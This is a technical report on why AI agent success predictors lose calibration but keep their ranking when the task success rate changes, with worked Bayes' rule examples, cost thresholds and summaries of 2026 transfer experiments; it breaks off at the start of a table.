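# Changing success rates across AI agent environments, and how to correct success predictions for them

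## What a success predictor is, and how calibration differs from ranking

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser. Its scaffold is the software that gives the model instructions, executes its commands and returns the results. Agents often fail, and a failing run can look much like a successful one until someone checks the result. A success predictor is any method that estimates the probability that an agent's run will complete its task. Developers use that probability to decide which runs to continue, abandon or check by hand.

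A success predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often runs succeed. Discrimination, or ranking, is how reliably it scores successful runs above failed ones. A predictor can do well on one and badly on the other. This matters because agents succeed at very different rates in different settings, and a change in the success rate spoils calibration but can leave the ranking intact.

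### Runs, outcomes and evidence

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a sequence of events, each consisting of an action and the resulting observation. It defines an agent as a scaffold paired with a model, so the same model in a new scaffold counts as a new agent.

Every run ends with an outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each environment, meaning a set of tasks with their tools and checks, has its own rule for scoring y. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues from Python projects, y is 1 if the agent's final patch passes the project's tests. In robotics, *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a success if its total reward reaches a set threshold. Scoring is less reliable for free-form answers. *Agentic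 Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) used another language model to compare each answer with the reference answer, and this judge agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time on the sample that was checked. So a few per cent of the labels used to test a predictor are probably wrong.

The base rate is the share of an agent's runs that succeed in a given environment. It needs a stated unit, because the rate per step and the rate per run can differ greatly. If a run succeeds only when all 20 of its steps succeed, and each step succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, about 36% of runs succeed. In this report, base rates are per run unless otherwise stated.

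The predictor takes evidence x and returns a probability p = f(x). The evidence may be the finished run, the final answer alone, or only the steps so far. In the last case, the predictor can give a new p after every step.

### Kinds of success predictor

Four kinds are common:

- Stated confidence: the developer adds an instruction to the agent's prompt asking how sure it is, as a percentage, and reads off the reply.
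- Token-probability score: the developer averages the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (word fragments) it wrote, over the last step or over the whole run.
- Probe on internal activations: a small model, trained on past runs with known outcomes, converts the numbers inside the agent's neural network into a probability.
- Separately trained classifier: a model trained on past runs computes a probability from features that an outsider can record, such as error messages, edits and test results.

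The categories overlap a little in practice. Zhang and colleagues train a logistic regression on 48 statistics about token probabilities, such as how these probabilities change from step to step, so their method is a trained classifier that uses token probabilities. Shi and colleagues use decision trees that take as input the agent's behaviour, the text of the run and, where a benchmark publishes one, the reference solution.

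Access to the model often determines which predictor to use. Probes need the model's activations, which companies selling a model through an API often do not expose. Stated confidence needs neither activations nor labelled runs. Token probabilities need no labels either, but they measure how predictable the agent's actions were, not whether the task will succeed. In an example from Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, an agent takes two actions. The first determines whether the run succeeds, and the agent always gets it right. The second makes no difference, so the agent picks at random between two options. Every run succeeds, yet the probability of the last action is 0.5. They therefore argue for calibrating on the outcomes of whole runs, even when action probabilities are the only input.

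### What the number is for

Each use of the predicted probability of success, p, compares it with a threshold. Suppose finishing a run costs another $3 and a success is worth $6. Continuing pays when 6p is more than 3, which means p is above 0.5. Below that, the developer should stop early. Or suppose an uncaught failure costs $100, and a person who would catch any failure can check a finished run for $30. Having the person check the run pays when 100(1 − p) is more than 30, which means p is below 0.7. Retrying also has a threshold, which depends on the price of a fresh attempt and its chance of success.

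Shi and colleagues built their predictor to make benchmarks cheaper by stopping runs early. One pass over SWE-bench Verified with a frontier model costs several hundred dollars, and much of that money goes to steps that no longer affect the result. In one 45-step run they describe, the agent made its only change to the source code at step 23. The change was correct, and the remaining steps were all testing. Their system has one classifier for success and one for failure, and it stops the run and records the predicted outcome once either probability reaches its threshold.

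On SWE-bench Verified, with both thresholds at 0.95, the system stopped about 35% of runs, predicted 95% of those correctly and saved 26% of all steps. Lowering the thresholds to 0.75 saved 63% of steps, but the average error in an agent's measured success rate grew from 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points. Someone choosing between these settings is assuming that a prediction made with 0.95 confidence has roughly a 95% chance of being correct.

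### Measuring calibration and ranking

A predictor is calibrated if, among the runs it gives probability p, a fraction p succeed. For example, about 70% of the runs it gives a 70% chance succeed. The table shows ten invented runs with three sets of predictions: the output of a success predictor (the "original" column), a constant prediction at the base rate, and the original predictions cut in half.

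| Run | Outcome y | Original | Constant | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Six of the ten runs succeed, so the base rate is 0.6.

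Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the runs into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its success rate, weighting each bin by its share of the runs. The original predictions form two bins of five runs each. Four runs succeed in the bin at 0.8 and two succeed in the bin at 0.4, so both gaps are zero and the ECE is zero. Halving the predictions lowers them to 0.4 and 0.2, but the success rates are still 0.8 and 0.4. The gaps are now 0.4 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30.

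AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect discrimination. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. In the original column, the success scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

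The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, and lower is better. Run 1 contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and run 5 contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Over all ten runs, the original predictions have a Brier score of 0.20.

| Measure | Original | Constant | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

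A success predictor can be good at calibration or ranking without being good at both. Predicting the average success rate for every run is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between runs. Halving every probability from a calibrated predictor keeps the runs in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the probabilities are now far too low.

The Brier score mixes the two, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues set out a standard way of separating them. Write F for the prediction and η(F) for the success rate among runs that receive that prediction. Then

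Brier score = E[(F − η(F))²] + E[η(F)(1 − η(F))],

where E is the average over runs. The term with F − η(F) is calibration error, squared where ECE uses the absolute gap. The term with η(F)(1 − η(F)) is the uncertainty that remains within each group of runs sharing a prediction, and it shrinks as the predictor separates successes from failures. For the original predictions the sum is 0 + 0.20, for the constant 0 + 0.24, and for the halved ones 0.10 + 0.20. So the halved predictor gets a worse Brier score than a constant that carries no information about individual runs, although its ranking is as good as ever. The constant's score is a useful yardstick, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues plot it as a reference line against their own predictors.

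When the ranking is fine, how much bad calibration matters depends on how the developer chooses the threshold. If they stop any run below 0.5, the original predictions lead them to stop runs 6 to 10 and lose two successes. The halved predictions lead them to stop all ten runs and lose six. If the developer has labelled runs from this environment and can see that 0.25 is now the right cut-off, the halved predictor gives the same decisions as the original. But a threshold calculated from costs, like the $3 and $6 above, relies on the probabilities being accurate, so bad calibration costs money.

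The ten runs here illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to test a predictor. If each of the five runs predicted at 0.8 truly had an 80% chance of success, exactly four would succeed only 41% of the time. A perfectly calibrated predictor will therefore usually show some ECE in a small sample. The ECE also depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins.

In real agent data, too, calibration can improve without ranking improving. Zhang and colleagues scored runs on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by the average token probability in the last step. The ECE was 0.424 and the AUROC 0.614. They then applied temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses all the scores using a single fitted constant. The scores became much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.139, but were still poor at telling good runs from bad, with an AUROC of 0.610. (A rescaling that preserves order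 should not change the AUROC at all. The small difference presumably comes from fitting the constant separately on different parts of the data.)

### How widely base rates vary in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable models are a convenient example because they have results on many benchmarks. R&D World (2026) lists the June figures for Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic's own documentation, and Agentpedia adds a tool-use result and the scaffold for one of the tests. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* includes low scores from the same launch. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports the November results for Fable 5.2. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 on private code licensed from companies.

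| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (GitHub issues) | Fable 5 | not named | 95.0% | R&D World |
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop computer use) | Fable 5 | not named | 85.0% | R&D World |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Fable 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 84.3% | Agentpedia |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder code changes) | Fable 5 | not named | 80.0% | R&D World |
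| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | Fable 5.2 | not named | 69.9% | Franzen |
| Toolathlon (tool use across 32 applications) | Fable 5 | not named | 61.7% | Agentpedia |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (patches fit to merge) | Fable 5.2 | not named | 49.1% | Franzen |
| Real-SWE (private company code) | Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% | Specific Labs |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Fable 5 | not named | 13.3% | CodingFleet |

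Fable 5's success rate ranges from 95% to 13% across environments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a similarly wide range, from 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (in the Codex CLI scaffold) to 2.1% on the legal benchmark.

These scores are rough guides to base rates. Some benchmarks give partial credit, so a score may not be the share of runs that succeeded, and a score reported without its scaffold doesn't fully identify the agent. According to Agentpedia, a safety fallback was triggered in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, so its score mixes runs with and without the fallback. Real-SWE has only ten tasks and 640 scored runs across eight agents, or about 80 runs each.

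The 95% at the top deserves the most suspicion. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. It lists contamination of training data and errors in the reference answers among the problems with such benchmarks. The much lower rate on private code is consistent with these problems, though the private tasks may just be harder.

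Base rates also vary within one company's daily work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help, but does not name the models or scaffolds. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For a predictor calibrated in March, the base rate would have doubled by October, even on tasks of the same length at the same company.

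## Why a change in the success rate breaks calibration and leaves ranking intact

The probability that a run will succeed depends on what the run looks like and on how often runs succeed in that environment. When a developer moves a predictor to a new environment, it uses evidence from each new run, but its probabilities still reflect the old success rate. Bayes' rule gives the size of the resulting error and shows why it doesn't change the order of the runs.

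### A worked example

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4, and a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.25. For a run with evidence x, Bayes' rule in odds form is

odds of success given x = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)].

The fraction containing x is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common this evidence is among successes than among failures. The other fraction is the base-rate odds.

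Suppose an automatic check flags 80% of successful runs and 30% of failed runs as good. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, for a flagged run and 0.2/0.7, or 0.286, for an unflagged run. In the source environment 80% of runs succeed, so the odds of success before the check are 4. A flagged run has odds of 4 × 2.67 = 10.67, which is a probability of 0.914. An unflagged run has odds of 4 × 0.286 = 1.14, which is a probability of 0.533. A predictor that returns these two probabilities is perfectly calibrated in the source environment.

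Now the developer uses the predictor in an environment where only 20% of runs succeed. Of 1,000 runs, 200 succeed and 800 fail. The check flags 160 of the successes and 240 of the failures, so only 160 of the 400 flagged runs succeed, or 40%. Among the 600 unflagged runs, 40 succeed, or 6.7%. But the predictor takes only the flag as input, so it still returns 0.914 for flagged runs and 0.533 for unflagged runs.

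| | Source (80% succeed) | Target (20% succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a "good" flag | 70% | 40% |
| Correct prediction with a flag | 0.914 | 0.40 |
| Correct prediction without a flag | 0.533 | 0.067 |
| Average of the old predictions | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| ECE of the old predictions | 0 | 0.49 |
| Brier score of the old predictions | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| AUROC of the old predictions | 0.75 | 0.75 |

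The gap between the predicted and actual success rates is 0.514 for flagged runs and 0.467 for unflagged ones, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.514 + 0.6 × 0.467, or about 0.49. The Brier score is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 for every run. The AUROC is the same in both environments. A random success has a higher prediction than a random failure in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs and the same prediction in 38%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75.

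The average prediction falls from 0.80 to 0.69 because fewer runs get a flag, but that drop is less than a fifth of the 60-point drop in the success rate.

### The factor r

The same reasoning works for any two base rates. If the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence stays the same, moving from base rate s to base rate t multiplies every run's odds by

r = [t/(1 − t)] / [s/(1 − s)].

In the example, r = 0.25/4 = 0.0625, so the correct odds are a sixteenth of the old ones. In terms of probabilities, an old prediction p should become rp/(1 − p + rp). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proved an equivalent formula for any two-class problem.

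Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, so the new log-odds are the old log-odds plus ln r. Here ln r is −2.77 for every run.

A developer can also cause this shift without changing environments. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives the example of a medical study that recruits as many sick people as healthy ones. A classifier trained on that sample has a 50% base rate built in, whatever the disease's real frequency. The same happens if a developer trains a success predictor on equal numbers of successful and failed runs and then uses it where 20% succeed. In that case r is 0.25, and a prediction of 0.8 should be corrected to 0.5.

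### What the derivation assumes

The likelihood ratio stays the same only if P(x|y) does. Successful runs in the target environment must produce the same evidence, in the same proportions, as successful runs in the source environment, and likewise for failures. A change in the success rate that leaves P(x|y) fixed is called label shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) illustrates it with an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it causes the same symptoms as before. For agents this is a strong assumption, since harder tasks may change what failures look like as well as how often they occur.

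Label shift differs from covariate shift, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) defines as a change in the mix of inputs while P(y|x) stays the same. Under covariate shift, the old predictions would still be correct for each run, even if the overall success rate fell because there were more unpromising runs. So a change in the overall success rate alone doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong.

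In the worked example, though, covariate shift can't explain the success rate of 0.20, because the predictor only returns 0.914 or 0.533, and no mix of the two averages 0.20. Calibrated predictions must average to the base rate. If their average differs from it, they are miscalibrated, whatever kind of shift caused the difference, and the ECE is at least as large as that difference.

The formula also assumes that the old predictions are correct in the source environment, because Elkan's theorem is about true probabilities. Multiplying the odds by r will not fix a predictor that was already 10 points too high there.

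### Why the order stays the same and the errors differ

Adding the same constant to every run's log-odds doesn't change their order. Probability rises with log-odds, so ranking the runs by probability gives the same order. Shi and colleagues recalibrate the raw scores of their early-stopping classifiers with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. As they note, this doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC, though the multiplier has to be positive. A change of base rate is the special case where the multiplier is 1 and the added number is ln r.

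The error in probability is not constant, however. The table shows what happens to various predictions when r = 0.0625.

| Old prediction | Old log-odds | New log-odds | Correct prediction | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.82 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | −0.58 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −2.77 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
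| 0.10 | −2.20 | −4.97 | 0.007 | 0.09 |

A shift of 2.77 in log-odds changes a probability a lot in the middle of the scale and only a little near 0 or 1. The old prediction overstates the correct one most when the two are equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides, as 0.8 and 0.2 are. So subtracting 60 points from every prediction to match the 60-point fall in the success rate would be badly wrong for most runs.

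A prediction based on very strong evidence stays fairly high when the success rate falls from 80% to 20%. A run given 0.99 at the higher rate still has an 86% chance of success at the lower one. But such evidence is rare. A prediction of 0.9 requires a likelihood ratio of 2.25 where 80% of runs succeed and 36 where 20% do.

The ranking is also reliable only within one environment. Suppose a developer combines runs from both environments in a single queue. An unflagged run from the easy environment has a 53% chance of success, and a flagged run from the hard one has a 40% chance. The old predictions are 0.533 for the easy run and 0.914 for the hard run, so they rank the hard run first. If each environment supplies half the runs, the old predictions have an AUROC of 0.75 on the combined queue, compared with 0.88 for the correct ones.

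### What happens to a fixed threshold

In the earlier example, an uncaught failure costs $100 and a check costs $30, so accepting a run unchecked is cheaper on average if its chance of success is above 0.7. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that the best threshold for a calibrated agent is one minus the cost of a check divided by the cost of a failure, here 1 − 30/100. The formula doesn't include the base rate, so 0.7 is still the right threshold in the new environment, but the developer is comparing it with miscalibrated probabilities.

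With the old predictions, a threshold of 0.7 accepts every flagged run. Label shift changes how many runs succeed and fail, but this threshold always accepts 80% of successes and 30% of failures, because those rates depend only on P(x|y).

| Base rate | Runs accepted | Accepted runs that fail | Cost per run, old predictions | Cost per run, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 8.6% | $15 | $15 |
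| 60% | 60% | 20% | $24 | $24 |
| 40% | 50% | 36% | $33 | $30 |
| 20% | 40% | 60% | $42 | $30 |

As the base rate falls, the threshold accepts fewer runs, but the acceptance rate drops by less than half while the share of accepted runs that fail grows sevenfold. At a base rate of 20%, the developer would do better to ignore the predictor and have a person check every run.

At a base rate of 60%, the old predictions are too high (0.914 for flagged runs, where 0.80 is correct), but the decisions are still right because both values are above 0.7. The old threshold starts to cost money only when the base rate drops below about 47%. A predictor with many possible values would have some runs close to the threshold, so even a small shift would cause losses.

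DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe miscalibration as a shift in the effective threshold. If an agent overstates its chance of being right by a constant μ, a threshold of τ works like one of τ − μ, and the expected loss rises with the size of μ. A change in the base rate also shifts the effective threshold, but the constant is in log-odds rather than probability. With r = 0.0625, a developer who accepts runs scored above 0.7 actually accepts any run with more than a 13% chance of success.

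*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) measures this kind of failure for coding agents with a signed gap. The gap is the average predicted chance of success for runs that a predictor stops early as successes, minus the share of those runs that succeed. The flagged runs here would have a gap of 0 in the source environment and 0.51 in the target.

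The amount of damage varies across experiments on other classifiers. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski et al., 2023) reports tests of neural networks trained on 30 medical image tasks, using test subsets where the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the size of the shift. On the 24 two-class tasks, cut-offs tuned on balanced data did not carry over to the new proportions.

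Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, found much smaller effects. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options, with a confidence threshold fixed in advance. Over 200 moderate simulated shifts, the average error rate among accepted decisions rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial sentiment and from 3.1% to 3.9% on question types. The shifts were random draws centred on the original class mix, and the tasks had at least three classes, so gains on one class could offset losses on another. Moving an agent to much harder tasks causes one large shift in one direction, which is closer to what Godau and colleagues simulated. Both teams resampled existing test sets, which guarantees that the label shift assumption holds, so neither result shows how often it holds in practice.

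### Moving from a low success rate to a high one

The reverse shift, from a low success rate to a high one, makes the predictor underconfident. If the developer calibrates it at a success rate of 20% and then uses it where the rate is 80%, r is 16. The predictor returns 0.40 and 0.067 when the correct probabilities are 0.914 and 0.533, and the ECE is 0.50.

With the threshold of 0.7, a person now checks every run, at $30 each. Correct predictions would let the flagged runs through and lower the cost to $15 per run. The old predictions also lead to wrong decisions about early stopping. In the earlier $3 and $6 example, the developer continues a run only if its prediction is above 0.5. Both correct predictions are above 0.5 and both old ones are below it, so the developer stops every run, even though 80% would have succeeded, and gives up an average of $1.80 per run.

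This can happen just because agents improve. OpenAI's estimates rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, which makes r about 2.9. Under label shift, a run with a 0.4 chance of success in March would have about a 0.66 chance in October. A developer still using the March predictions would stop that run.

Needless stops are also harder to notice than accepted failures. A bad patch that gets accepted may break something, which leads someone to investigate. When the developer stops a run that would have succeeded, nobody finds out, unless the developer tests for this by letting a few runs finish that they would normally stop.

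*StopLoss* (2026) avoids part of the problem by setting its stopping threshold using successful runs alone. It takes the highest stop score that each successful calibration run reached, then sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of these runs would have been stopped. With 90 successful runs and a limit of 5%, the rule stops at most four. Under label shift, successful runs have the same distribution in every environment, so the expected share of them that the rule stops doesn't depend on the base rate.

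Even with this limit, the share of stopped runs that would have succeeded depends on the base rate. Suppose the rule stops 5% of the runs that would succeed and 60% of the runs that would fail. About 2% of the stopped runs would have succeeded if the base rate is 20%, compared with 25% if the base rate is 80%. Whether the rule is worth using therefore still depends on the base rate.

### Why AUROC doesn't reveal the problem

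Every pair of runs that counts towards the AUROC has one success and one failure, so the AUROC doesn't depend on how common successes are. Only P(x|y) matters, and under label shift that is the same in both environments. Because only the order of the scores counts, scores of 0.914 and 0.533 give the same AUROC as 0.40 and 0.067.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the choice of threshold because, as *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) points out, it covers all possible thresholds. Precision, the share of accepted runs that succeed, depends on both the threshold and the base rate. In the worked example, precision falls from 91% to 40% while AUROC stays at 0.75.

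That stability is useful for judging whether a predictor's evidence is informative. Godau and colleagues recommend measures that either don't depend on class frequencies or use the frequencies expected in deployment, because ordinary scores transfer badly. In their experiments, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positives found, changed by up to 0.46 between development and deployment data. But a developer who has only checked AUROC in the new environment doesn't know whether tasks with a predicted success probability of 0.9 still succeed 90% of the time.

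Other overall figures can hide dangerous errors too. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that decides which lung cancer patients to clear without human review. About 23% of the patients had the outcome the system was meant to catch. Even if the system's predictions were guaranteed to include the true outcome for 90% of all patients, they could still miss it for up to 44% of the patients in that group. Li and colleagues therefore count how many of these patients the system clears without review. For agents, the equivalent is to count failures among the accepted runs, which requires checking at least some of those runs in the new environment.

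## What happens when agent success predictors are moved to harder tasks

Experiments with real agents partly match the theory. In the clearest case, a predictor moved to much harder questions overstates success by about 50 percentage points but still ranks the new runs as well as a predictor trained on them. In other cases, the ranking also gets worse, or calibration worsens less than the change in success rate would suggest. Agents' own stated confidence is also far too high on hard tasks, but mostly for other reasons.

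### A predictor trained on one benchmark and used on another

Zhang and colleagues report the most extensive transfer results, using a logistic regression on token-probability statistics. Nineteen of its 48 features measure how the probabilities change from step to step, 14 describe the first and last steps, ten measure how much the probabilities fluctuate, and five record the length of the run and its steps. The model multiplies each feature by a fitted weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of success. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, stops it from fitting noise in a few hundred runs. A "reduced" version uses a penalty that sets many weights to zero, leaving about 14 features on one benchmark and eight on another. The results below are for the reduced version unless stated otherwise.

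The agent was GPT-4.1 in smolagents, a lightweight scaffold in which the model acts by writing Python code. It attempted up to 500 tasks from each of eight benchmarks:

- SimpleQA: short factual questions
- HotpotQA: questions that require several documents
- StrategyQA: questions with short answers and unstated reasoning steps
- MATH500: competition mathematics
- GPQA: the graduate-level science questions, here without their multiple-choice options
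- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions on many subjects
- HLE (Humanity's Last Exam): questions that are hard even for experts
- GAIA: assistant tasks that involve websites, documents and several tools

Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to others. They compared it with a predictor trained on the target benchmark and tested on held-out runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers.

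| Trained on | Used on | ECE, transferred | ECE, direct | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, direct | Target success rate (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 | 92% |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 | 83% |
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 | 73% |
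| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 | 83% |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 | 30–70% |

The success rates in the last column are rough estimates from the Brier scores of the directly trained predictors. If the success rate is t, always predicting t gives a Brier score of t(1 − t), and a weak predictor does only a little better. On HLE the Brier score was 0.090, so the success rate must be near 10% or near 90%, and 10% is more likely because the questions are hard. The same method gives about 85% for MMLU-Pro and 82% for SimpleQA. It is much less precise for GPQA, because t(1 − t) hardly changes when t is near 0.5.

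On HLE, the predictor trained on MMLU-Pro ranks runs as well as one trained on HLE itself, but its ECE is 16 times as high. The Brier scores suggest that the error is similar for most runs. The transferred predictor's Brier score is 0.349, of which about 0.09 would remain even with good calibration. The other 0.26 or so is the average squared gap between prediction and success rate. Its square root is 0.51, almost the same as the average gap of 0.504. If the gap varied widely between runs, the square root would be clearly larger than the average gap. So the predictor gave an average probability of about 0.60 to runs that succeeded about 10% of the time. Temperature scaling couldn't fix this, because it never moves a prediction from one side of 0.5 to the other.

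### Does the success rate explain the error on HLE?

Zhang and colleagues blame a shift in reasoning patterns. They argue that MMLU-Pro leads the agent to reason about multiple-choice options, while MATH500 requires open-ended answers and HLE requires complex planning. They say transfer to StrategyQA is good because its answer format is similar.

The MATH500 results count against this explanation. MATH500's answers are also open-ended, yet the transferred predictor's ECE is only three points worse than a directly trained predictor's. MATH500 and StrategyQA differ in format, but both have success rates close to MMLU-Pro's. HLE is the only one of the three targets with a very different success rate, and it also has the only very large error.

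The reverse transfer also fits the base-rate account. A predictor trained on HLE and used on MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.690 and an AUROC of 0.696, compared with an AUROC of 0.749 for one trained directly on MMLU-Pro. A weak predictor calibrated at a 10% success rate rarely predicts a probability far above 10%. If it predicts 10 to 15% where 85% of runs succeed, its ECE will be 0.70 to 0.75, slightly above the measured 0.690.

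Even so, the move from MMLU-Pro to HLE involves more than label shift. Under label shift alone, the AUROC would have stayed at the 0.749 measured on MMLU-Pro, but it fell to 0.645. Training directly on HLE gives no better ranking, so the features probably contain less information about success there.

The error is also, surprisingly, smaller than pure label shift would produce. For a calibrated predictor, the average prediction among failed runs equals the Brier score divided by the failure rate, which on MMLU-Pro is about 0.117/0.15, or 0.78. If failed runs on HLE resembled those on MMLU-Pro, they would have the same average prediction, and the ECE on HLE would be nearly 0.7. The actual average prediction on HLE is about 0.60, so predictions were lower than label shift alone would imply, but not nearly low enough to match the lower success rate.

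A base-rate correction would therefore lower predictions too much. Moving from an 85% success rate to 10% gives r = 0.02, which turns a prediction of 0.60 into 0.03. About 10% of such runs succeed, so 0.03 is still much more accurate than 0.60. These calculations depend on inferred success rates, and a difference of a few points on MMLU-Pro would change them noticeably.

HotpotQA is a clearer exception. Its success rate is also far above HLE's, but a predictor trained on it had an ECE of only 0.129 on HLE, with an AUROC of 0.645. The predictor's average prediction on HLE can't have been much above 0.23. The features and weights it had learned happened to give HLE runs low scores. So a developer can't work out the size of the error from the two success rates alone.

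The move from SimpleQA to GPQA shows another kind of failure. A lower success rate could explain some of the increase in ECE, but it can't explain why the transferred predictor ranks runs less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.629 compared with 0.706 for direct training. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is more convincing here: the most informative features on GPQA come mainly from the first and last steps, while on SimpleQA they are spread more evenly over the run. Adding a constant to the log-odds can't correct the predictor's weights for this difference.

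The good ranking on HLE may not carry over to other models either. When the agent used GPT-4o, the transfer from MMLU-Pro to HLE gave an ECE of 0.457, similar to the earlier result, but the AUROC was only 0.545. Calibration can also fail when the tasks stay the same. When a predictor was moved between agents on SWE-bench Verified, Cao found errors that persisted after a base-rate correction.

### Calibration where success is rare

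A low success rate doesn't in itself make calibration difficult. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained and tested predictors separately in each of three coding environments (Bash, SQL and Python). They ran three small open-weight models, with success rates from 22.5% to 71.3%. Their predictors included the method from Zhang and colleagues and a probe on the model's activations at the end of each action.

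| Model and environment | Success rate | Token-feature predictor: AUROC | Token-feature predictor: ECE | Probe: AUROC | Probe: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.743 | 0.052 | 0.842 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.743 | 0.095 | 0.814 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.645 | 0.038 | 0.784 | 0.040 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.698 | 0.075 | 0.650 | 0.042 |

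Calibration error was somewhat higher in Bash, but sampling noise may account for much of the difference, because Bash had only 200 tasks and the other environments had about 1,000 each. On Python, with 971 tasks, both predictors were well calibrated at a success rate of 35.6%.

Mammen and colleagues did not move predictors between environments, but we can estimate the necessary correction from the success rates. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's odds of success in Bash are about 0.20 times its odds in SQL (r = 0.20). Under label shift, a prediction of 0.80 from the SQL predictor should therefore be lowered to 0.45 in Bash.

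Of the predictors tested on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in Bash, the one fitted to the average token probability alone had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.006. Its AUROC was 0.482, so it did little more than predict the base rate.

### Training on several benchmarks at once

If a predictor trained on one benchmark learns that benchmark's success rate, training on several benchmarks might help. Zhang and colleagues trained one predictor on roughly 3,400 runs from seven of their benchmarks and applied it to GAIA.

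| Predictor used on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
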